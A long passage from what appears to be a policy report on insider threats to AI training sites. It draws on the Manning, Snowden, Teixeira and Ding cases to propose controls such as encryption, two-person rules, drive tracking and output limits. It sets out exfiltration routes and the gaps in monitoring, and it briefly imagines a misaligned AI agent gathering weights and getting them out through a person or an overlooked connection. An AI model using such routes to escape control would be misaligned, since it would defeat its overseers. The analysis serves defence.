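US government guidance is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, which analyses threats to AI data centres and gives basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes a passage saying that protecting training data "sometimes" requires physical air-gapping. The passage is about keeping the data untainted and lawful, so, like the 2008 ban on flash drives, it does little to prevent theft.

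*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a paper from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, focuses more on theft. It treats training sites as a distinct kind of infrastructure because they hold model weights, proprietary algorithms and training data in one place. It includes "sophisticated insider threats" among the dangers.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a different reason for keeping weights at a few physical sites. If countries agreed to limit how they used AI, each would want to monitor every running copy of the others' models, which is impossible if copies have leaked. A site would have to convince foreign inspectors that its own staff couldn't remove the weights. That would be much harder than convincing the site's owners, and even owners can struggle to keep track of who is able to move data, as the NSA did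 when it tried to count its transfer agents after 2013.

### Does any developer claim protection from its own staff?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has changed its public position on insiders more than once. It protects its most powerful models with a set of measures called ASL-3. The security part of that standard at first explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude "sophisticated insiders" and insiders compromised by a state.

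A footnote to version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, defined "sophisticated" insiders as people who had, or could temporarily request, access to systems that process model weights. The exclusion therefore covered the employees best placed to steal the weights, however unskilled they were. The company still promised robust controls against "basic" insiders, who had no such access.

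The policy also promised protection against corporate espionage teams. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that this must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three supply Anthropic with computing, so the dispute raises the question of whether another company's employees count as insiders when they maintain the machines.

The company replaced that policy in 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. One of those recommendations is that, once AI systems can automate AI research, developers should be able to argue strongly that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The necessary controls would cover the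 chief executive and the most privileged technical staff.

That goal is much broader than the 2025 standard, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It does not claim to have the protection from privileged staff that they call for. It plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and monitor insiders more closely. In an appendix, it also promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it will require a strong argument along the lines of the recommendations and delay development if necessary.

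There is less evidence about other developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some have committed to securing weights against insider threats. That could mean stopping an ordinary employee, which is a much weaker claim than being able to withstand a malicious administrator.

Anthropic has also tested air-gapped work on a small scale. In February 2026, according to its *Previous goals*, the company proposed a "mock secure research environment" with isolated networks, limited remote connections and physical security. By May, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. On 19 October it reported that it had built a prototype and planned to put some inference systems, which run finished models, into isolated environments soon.

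The company put most of its effort into measuring how much the isolation would reduce productivity. That measurement is useful because people who find a control too slow tend to look for ways around it. But the company did not focus on physical controls to match the isolation, and Manning and Teixeira physically carried their material out.

### Who would work inside

The table lists the people an isolated training site would need. Their access would depend on how the site is built, so the middle column describes ordinary duties at a site without strict internal limits.

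| Role | What they could reach | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Training code, results, internal discussions and often the weights | Manning, an analyst with wide access |
| Cluster administrators | Storage, user accounts, running jobs and sometimes the logs | Snowden |
| Hardware technicians | Servers, storage drives and the chips that do the training | Teixeira, who maintained workstations |
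| Transfer staff | Every file and drive that crosses the gap | The NSA's data transfer agents |
| Guards | Doors, bags and camera footage | None of the convicted leakers |
| Outside contractors | Cooling, power or equipment under repair | Martin and Winner, though both had clearances |

Researchers are the hardest group to restrict without slowing the work, because training, fine-tuning and some research into how a model works need its weights. Under the SL5 draft, researchers would submit signed code to the enclave and never handle the weight files, so a thief would have to get malicious code past testing. Anthropic's 2024 plans also included research tools that gave no direct access to weights.

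Cluster administrators run the many linked computers on which a model trains. At a site that divides duties badly, one administrator could copy the weights and then delete the log entry for the copy. Administrators also have a convincing excuse for moving large amounts of data, as Snowden did.

A technician may not need an account at all. Someone who replaces a failed storage drive also gets the data on it if the site hasn't encrypted it. Training chips are a weak point too. Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers' threat models for current commercial chips exclude physical attacks, which a technician could attempt.

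Guards and cleaners usually have no access to data, but they can let items past a search or leave them inside the site. For an administrator who is stealing data, a guard who agrees not to search one person's bag may be more useful than a second administrator would be.

Some users of the site would be AI agents, programs that write code and run experiments with permissions like those of staff. Thiergart and colleagues describe misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat, but leave measures specific to such models for later drafts. Anthropic wants, by January 2027, to have comprehensive records of its critical development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. An air gap should hinder an agent more than a person, because an agent can't carry a drive out of the building. It could still gather data very quickly and then rely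 on a person or an overlooked connection to get the data out.

### What they could take

The final weights are the obvious target, but the site would also hold checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model that developers save regularly during training so they can restart after a failure. A checkpoint from late in the run may be almost as capable as the finished model. It is often several times larger because it also stores data used only for further training, but a thief could discard that data.

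Old checkpoints are easy to neglect. Schulte copied an out-of-date backup at the CIA, and if a site puts its best controls on the final weights, an insider could similarly copy an older checkpoint that is nearly equivalent to them.

Training code is far smaller than a model's weights and, because it is text like the SIGACTs, it compresses well. A thief would also need data and an enormous amount of computing power to train a working model. For a rival company or a state that already has both, the code could save months of failed experiments.

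The smallest things an insider could take are ideas. A researcher might need only a sentence to explain which change to the training method worked, or which promising approach failed after the company had spent a year on it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and warns that some of it can pass in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND considers these insights far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's expertise. Employees also lawfully take some of this knowledge to their next jobs, and it is difficult to distinguish general skill from trade secrets.

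An air gap is therefore most useful for protecting the largest files. It does almost nothing about what people remember when they go home.

### How big is a model?

The companies with the leading closed models do not publish their sizes, but openly published models give a rough idea. Take one with about 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At 8 bits, or one byte, for each parameter, the file is

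1.05 trillion × 1 byte = 1.05 terabytes.

This model would fill about 1,500 CDs of 700 megabytes each, whereas Manning's two tables of war reports fitted on one. Manning would have needed just over four years to carry it out at one disc per shift, every day of the year, and the model would have been obsolete by then.

But the whole file fits on one modern pocket-sized drive. A fast drive that writes a gigabyte per second could store it in about 18 minutes, and a slow one at a tenth of that speed would take about three hours. Snowden said filling one memory card could take eight hours. Harold Martin's 50 terabytes of storage would have held 47 copies of this model.

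*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies remote attackers, who have to send the weights out over a network. Its threat model explicitly excludes physical insiders, who could copy the weights to a USB drive. Compression would help insiders too, since storing each weight in 4 bits would halve the file size, usually with some loss of quality.

An insider could not take a large model out on paper. Printed at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, it would fill 700 million pages, or 1.4 million reams. Teixeira's method does work for a few pages of code or a description of a training technique.

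A thief who copies half of a database of diplomatic cables can still read every cable copied. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that part of a model, in contrast, is far less valuable than the whole, which seems right for most thefts. So interrupting the copying halfway would do much more good at a training site than it would have done on SIPRNet.

The large size still gives some protection because a terabyte leaving the storage system is easier to notice than a gigabyte. Size may have protected the CIA's Gold folder in the same way. This protection disappears if staff routinely move files that large, as they would whenever they saved a checkpoint.

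### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider theft at an AI company involved designs and software for the computers used to train AI models. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its supercomputing data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom networking component. Nothing in the published descriptions suggests he took model weights.

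Accounts of how much Ding took vary because the charges changed. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and a later indictment alleged more than 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. Ding downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google.

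While working at Google, he also founded a company in China, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google badge while he was in China promoting the company, to make it look as though he was at the office. Badge records are only useful for tracking people if the identity of the person holding the badge is also checked at the door.

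In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts on 20 August (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). He found too little evidence that, when Ding took the files, he knew or intended that this would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison on the remaining counts. Business Today reported that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

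Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Ding's sentence is much shorter than Teixeira's 15 years, although NDTV Profit reported that the standard range for Ding was only zero to six months, so the judge went above it. Their crimes were also different, as Teixeira had broken laws on national defence information. Still, an employee who takes a company's secrets may face a much weaker deterrent than a service member who takes the government's, even if the stolen technology matters to national security.

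### xAI and Xuechen Li

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models and left to join OpenAI. It accused him of copying trade secrets from his work laptop to personal storage the same day he received millions of dollars in company stock, and said he resigned three days later (CCN's *Elon Musk*). Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from any generative-AI role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that any secrets in his possession had been deleted. Deleting files does not remove what an engineer remembers, and a court can do little about that except keep him away from the work.

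xAI filed a separate suit against OpenAI in September 2025. Lin dismissed it for good on 15 June 2026, finding that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets or that he disclosed any in a recruitment presentation (Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*). That ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle whether Li had copied the files. None of these reports records a finding that he did.

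Both cases involve connected networks, so neither tests an air gap. An air gap would have kept Ding from reaching his cloud account. It might not have stopped the copying that xAI alleges, if Li's personal storage was a drive he could plug in. Ding could also have printed his 2,000 pages, or four reams, and taken them home a few sheets at a time.

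## What the three cases imply for controls at a training site

In the table, the months until discovery run from Manning's first disc, Snowden's first bulk downloads and Teixeira's first Discord posts.

| | Manning | Snowden | Teixeira |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Army intelligence analyst | Systems administrator, later an analyst, working for NSA contractors | Air National Guard IT specialist |
| Network | SIPRNet | NSANet and JWICS | JWICS |
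| Reason for access | Analysing reports on the war in Iraq | Running servers and moving files between them | Maintaining classified workstations |
| Gathering tool | Database exports; wget | wget, DownThemAll and his own scripts | Ordinary searches |
| Medium | Rewritable discs | Memory cards, by his own account | Handwritten notes, later paper documents |
| Warnings missed | Outbursts that supervisors did not report | CIA concerns that never reached the NSA; a colleague's question about his full drive | Four incidents, none fully reported to security officials |
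| Months until discovery | Between four and five | Almost eleven | About fourteen |
| How discovered | An online acquaintance told the authorities | He did not return from leave, and newspapers published the files | Documents spread from Discord to the press |

There is no public sign that a monitoring system raised the alarm in any of these cases. A training site can't count on an acquaintance or a newspaper to reveal a theft, because a company or government that received stolen weights would have every reason to keep quiet. The site therefore has to prevent the theft or detect it on its own.

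### Reaching the data

Snowden and Teixeira maintained systems through accounts that also opened the documents stored there.

A training site can let administrators restart failed jobs and technicians swap drives without letting them read the weights, as long as it encrypts the weights and gives the keys to other people. Encryption adds little protection if the administrator who runs the storage system also controls the keys.

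Encrypting stored files is routine. It is harder to protect weights while a model is running, because the chips need them in readable form. In an ordinary AI server, a host computer feeds data to the chips and can usually read their memory, so whoever controls the host can get at the weights. Thiergart and colleagues would take that power away from the host in four steps:

1. The weights reach the chip in encrypted form.
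2. The chip blocks the host from the memory that will hold them.
3. The chip decrypts them with a key from a secure component that the host can't reach.
4. After the computation, the chip encrypts the data again before reopening that memory to the host.

An administrator with full control of the host would then see only encrypted data. The chip could also prove its identity, and show which firmware it was running, before anyone sent it the weights.

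Current commercial chips do only part of this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a secure mode of the host's own processor. Approving each program separately also leaves a gap, because operations that are harmless alone may leak data in combination. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the firmware check the order of operations, or allowing only larger units of code that engineers have verified as a whole. Manufacturers need years to build such features into a chip, and the group isn't sure the features will be ready in time.

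Until they are, security depends heavily on who holds the keys. The draft standard requires two people to authorize operations on the weights, at least one of them from the top vetting tier, and suggests splitting a secret between them so that neither can act alone. The NIST control it builds on recommends rotating these duties to make collusion harder. Splitting the secret would also limit the damage from a borrowed password, like those Snowden allegedly asked colleagues for, because the borrower would still need the second approval.

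These controls do little to prevent leaks by researchers, who, like Manning, need wide access for their work. The best answer is probably to have them submit approved code instead of handling the weights, but this would slow them down, because much research involves trying something, looking at the result and trying again.

### Gathering the data

An alarm for large transfers would not work well at a training site. If the 1.05-terabyte model from the previous section had 5-terabyte checkpoints and the training run saved one every hour, the storage system would write 120 terabytes a day. Copying the finished weights would add less than 1 percent to that, well within normal variation. The NSA's traffic alerts missed Snowden for the same reason.

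A better system would check each copy against what should have happened, instead of using the daily total. The training job's account should write a checkpoint at a scheduled time to one of a few known locations. If a person's account reads the whole checkpoint, or the checkpoint is copied somewhere new, the software can raise an alert regardless of the file's size. It needs a record of who or what started the copy, which file was copied, where it went and whether an approved task called for it.

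Flagging unusual copying should work better at a training site than it would have at the NSA, because software does most of the copying and follows a regular pattern. Engineers fixing a failure at night will break that pattern, so there will still be false alarms. If a site has 500 users and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of them each day, that is five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year. A security team with enough people can handle that many, but some teams might start closing alerts without checking them.

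Whoever investigates should confirm the explanation with the person who supposedly requested the transfer, rather than accept a plausible answer, as Snowden's colleague seems to have done. The security team should also keep its logs on a separate system that the site's administrators can't change.

Fewer copies are easier to monitor. Manning described keeping backups on paper, on her own workstations, on a shared drive and on discs, a habit that made one more copy of a database look normal. A training site should track how many copies of each checkpoint exist and delete old ones on a schedule. Researchers may object, because old checkpoints help them study how a model develops. The site could keep a few of them under the same protection as the final weights.

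File records also don't show who got sensitive information from the model itself. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that an internal model can produce such information on demand, and it recommends logging what people ask internal models and what the models answer. Those logs would hold many of the company's best ideas, so they would need protection too.

### Carrying out the data

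The limit on outgoing data that Thiergart and colleagues propose for weight enclaves is expensive in lost capacity. For a copy of the 1.05-terabyte model to take a year to leave, the limit would have to be

1.05 trillion bytes ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 33 kilobytes per second.

Models write text in tokens, which average about four bytes in English, so the model could send at most about 8,300 tokens a second to people or programs outside the enclave. That is enough for about 165 AI agents, each writing 50 tokens a second. A company that wanted thousands of agents working on its research would find this limit very restrictive.

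Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. They have not settled on a threshold, and they say the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. A thief who stored each weight in 4 bits would halve the time the theft takes, so the limit needs some margin.

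Because the network exit is so narrow, a thief would have to use physical media or a person's memory. The site should therefore disable ports on every machine, including spares and those whose users have changed jobs, as Snowden had. It should also lock the racks and give the keys to people who don't service the equipment. Locks are a basic control, but the NSA was still leaving racks unlocked in 2016.

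Some transfers will still be necessary. Two-person control is only useful for these if the second person can tell what is on the drive, and file names are weak evidence of that. The transfer system could compute a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the contents change, and match it to an approved request. The second person could then check the contents against the request instead of trusting a colleague's description.

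Broken drives need the same attention. If a site had 10,000 drives and 1 percent failed each year, technicians would remove about two a week, and a drive that no longer works in a server may still hold readable data. The site should record each drive's serial number when it is installed, removed and destroyed, and have two people witness the destruction on the premises. The site would have to give up warranty returns for drives that held weights, but that cost is small compared with the harm from a leak. Someone should regularly compare the records to find any missing drives. Encrypting every drive would limit the harm from a mistake in the records.

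Thiergart and colleagues' first draft focuses on measures that take years to arrange and has no separate section on disposing of drives. The draft presumably leaves disposal to the existing government standards it builds on.

Exit searches are the weakest of these physical controls. A guard can't reliably find something the size of a fingernail, and searching everyone thoroughly every day would be intrusive and slow. Searches work better where the site bans all personal storage and electronics, because the guard can then stop any device without checking what is on it. At Manning's base, discs were so common that carrying one raised no suspicion. The draft standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones from protected areas and puts a pair of interlocking doors at every entrance and exit. The doors are meant to stop people from following one another through, but they would also be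 a convenient place for random searches.

To protect training code and notes, a site should also keep printers out of the enclaves and record what people print elsewhere.

### Reports, night shifts and background checks

At Otis, the warnings about Teixeira mostly went no further than his supervisors. An AI company should let any employee report a concern directly to a security team that doesn't answer to the unit's manager, and should make clear that telling the manager isn't enough. Company managers may have even more reason to hesitate to pass on a concern, since they may have hired the person and may need them to meet a deadline.

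Teixeira's supervisors kept quiet because they feared an overreaction. A site could ease that fear by limiting its first response to a report. It might review the person's recent activity or pause their access to one system, and suspend them only if it found something worse.

The draft standard would bring security, legal and personnel staff together in one insider-threat team. It reproduces NIST guidance, which says there is compelling evidence that some insider crimes follow disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues. That pattern fits Manning and, less clearly, Snowden. But most people who quarrel at work never steal anything, so such behaviour is better treated as a reason to check the logs than as evidence against anyone. NIST also warns that using personnel records this way raises serious privacy concerns.

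Night shifts need real two-person control, which Teixeira's crew of three lacked. Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorized people in protected areas at all times. Keeping two people on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 8.4 people working 40 hours each, compared with 4.2 for one person on duty, before allowing for holidays and sickness. All of them would need the strictest vetting. A site could save money by closing the enclaves to people at night and leaving repairs until morning, but a broken part might then delay an expensive training run.

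Contractors would need an escort from the top tier for their whole visit. The escort has to understand the work well enough to notice something odd, because someone who only stands in the room while a technician opens a server can confirm little more than that the technician was there.

Managers also need to be told the results of background checks, though usually only that someone's access is limited or that the person needs closer monitoring. Changes have to reach them quickly. The draft standard would rescreen people in its top tier every 13 months, but the CIA added its entry on Snowden only three weeks after the NSA had checked.

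California law complicates the vetting of job candidates, and most leading American AI companies have their headquarters there. An employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report must explain the inquiry to the candidate, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, testified to the Senate that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence because the candidate could read the assessment.

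A presidential memorandum of June 2026 may help. It directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form security partnerships with willing AI companies, and mentions help with vetting. The article suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. This would solve the legal problem, but employees would need a way to challenge a recommendation based on secret and possibly mistaken information.

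### Staff who object to the work

Manning and Snowden both said they wanted the public to know what the government was doing. A lawful way to object might have kept people with that motive from leaking, though neither case proves it. It would not have stopped Teixeira, who wasn't trying to expose wrongdoing, or someone working for a foreign government.

Current law offers AI employees partial protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power over the matter. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates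 to the person who made the report.

These protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A cluster administrator or hardware technician would often not be covered, though they may have the most access. A broader California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. Neither law gives anyone a general right to take a company's files to the press.

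Many objections are to lawful decisions, which whistleblower protection limited to illegal conduct does not cover. In their 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was insufficient because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Snowden had a similar problem, since he objected to programmes that the NSA's leaders had approved.

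In 2026 researchers have resigned from leading AI companies and criticized them in public. Some staff therefore have serious objections, and they can express them without stealing anything. A person who thinks a model is dangerous has little reason to release its weights, and is more likely to take internal test results or messages showing what the company's leaders knew. A good channel for objections should therefore do more to protect a company's documents than its weights. The main exception is an employee who believes everyone should have the model, and so has a reason to release the weights.

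An air gap makes lawful reporting harder because an employee can't show a regulator evidence held on the isolated network without breaking the rules on removal. The site should allow an approved outside reviewer to read the evidence on site. Contractors and technicians should be able to ask for such a review, and whoever receives the complaint should have enough authority to change the decision.

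This is worth including among the controls, mainly because it is cheap and because some of the objections may be right, but a site can't rely on it heavily.

### Is a training site easier to protect?

A training site has some advantages over the networks Manning, Snowden and Teixeira used. SIPRNet had hundreds of thousands of users, while a site for one company's models might need a few thousand at most, and far fewer would need access to the weights. A security team could know most of those people by name.

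The site also has one asset, the model weights, that matters much more than the rest, with training methods the main exception. Nevo and colleagues focus on weights because anyone who steals them gets the results of a company's spending on data, algorithms and computing all at once. It is much easier to give one very large file special treatment than to decide who needs each of 250,000 cables.

A company also has no duty to share its weights with other organizations, whereas government agencies were under pressure to share intelligence after 2001. But this advantage shrinks once the company sells access to the model, because it then has to send copies of the weights to the data centres that serve customers, and each of those is another site to protect. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a company that uses its best models mostly for its own research, which would keep the advantage longer.

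AI companies, however, have less control over their people than the government does. Engineers move between competitors, and California generally refuses to enforce noncompete agreements. The draft standard includes post-employment restrictions for its top tier, but it is unclear how strict a company could make them. Companies also can't investigate people as the government does, and Ding's case suggests that someone who steals from a company may face a much lighter sentence.

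Citizenship rules would be particularly disruptive. According to research cited by Just Security, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those in the United States, access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on 30 June.

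That order concerned access to models, not theft of weights, but it shows what a blunt rule about nationality could do to a training site. The article instead recommends scaling checks to each person's access, with the strictest for the few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. This seems right on security grounds too, since Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were all American citizens.

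Equipment at a training site also changes constantly, which gives people many innocent reasons to carry hardware in and out. The company running the site is under commercial pressure as well. Leaders at Otis had no competitors, but the Air Force Inspector General found that they still put immediate needs, such as granting people access, ahead of their security programme, and that a focus on getting tasks done with few resources had made the unit too permissive. A company that thinks a rival is two months ahead will find it much harder to keep 50 researchers waiting for a security review.

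Because the site's advantages lie mostly in its design and its disadvantages mostly in its people, a company should rely more than the government did on limiting what each person can do, and less on having chosen trustworthy people. The company can lose those advantages if it lets the number of users grow or keeps copies of the weights wherever is convenient. The site would then have the same problem of broad access as SIPRNet, on a smaller scale, with weaker background checks.

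### Cost and feasibility

The best evidence that very strong isolation is feasible concerns running finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites with strict internal divisions and data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction. It concludes that companies could build such sites today with proven technology, but that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for most uses. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

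Fixed software is especially restrictive for training, where engineers change the code all the time. Thiergart and colleagues try to ease this restriction by fixing the software only where it touches the weights and allowing more freedom elsewhere on the isolated network. Nobody has publicly shown that this works for a full-scale training run. According to MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is building mock data centres with leading AI companies, which should provide better evidence. Anthropic's prototype may also help, despite the company's earlier doubts.

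Public figures for the total cost are hard to find. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence blacked out the amount of extra money it authorized for insider threats in fiscal year 2014, but it did disclose that 60 percent was for detecting threats and 40 percent for continuous checks on cleared staff.

The likely costs vary enormously between measures. Thiergart and colleagues propose putting the computers that process the most sensitive models in shielded racks that weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. They also propose specially designed chips and buildings modelled on SCIFs. A company has to plan these measures years ahead, but the group hopes that once prepared, it could switch to the full standard within six months.

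The shielding would have done nothing about Manning, Snowden or Teixeira, though it might be essential against a foreign intelligence service. The measures most relevant to their cases are disabled ports, locked racks, a reliable list of drives, records of printing, and a security team that employees can call directly, all of which cost much less. Similarly, RAND says that its lower-level measures for protecting training methods closely match good practice that most leading developers may already follow. A company that can't yet afford the full standard could start with the cheaper measures.

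Even cheap controls need someone to maintain them after the first few months, and the public learned how much the NSA had left undone only through outside inspectors. The draft standard would let a company's own security chief certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives enough assurance, and judging by the NSA's record, it doesn't. Regular outside inspections would add to the cost, but without them the company's directors would have little way of knowing whether the other controls still worked.
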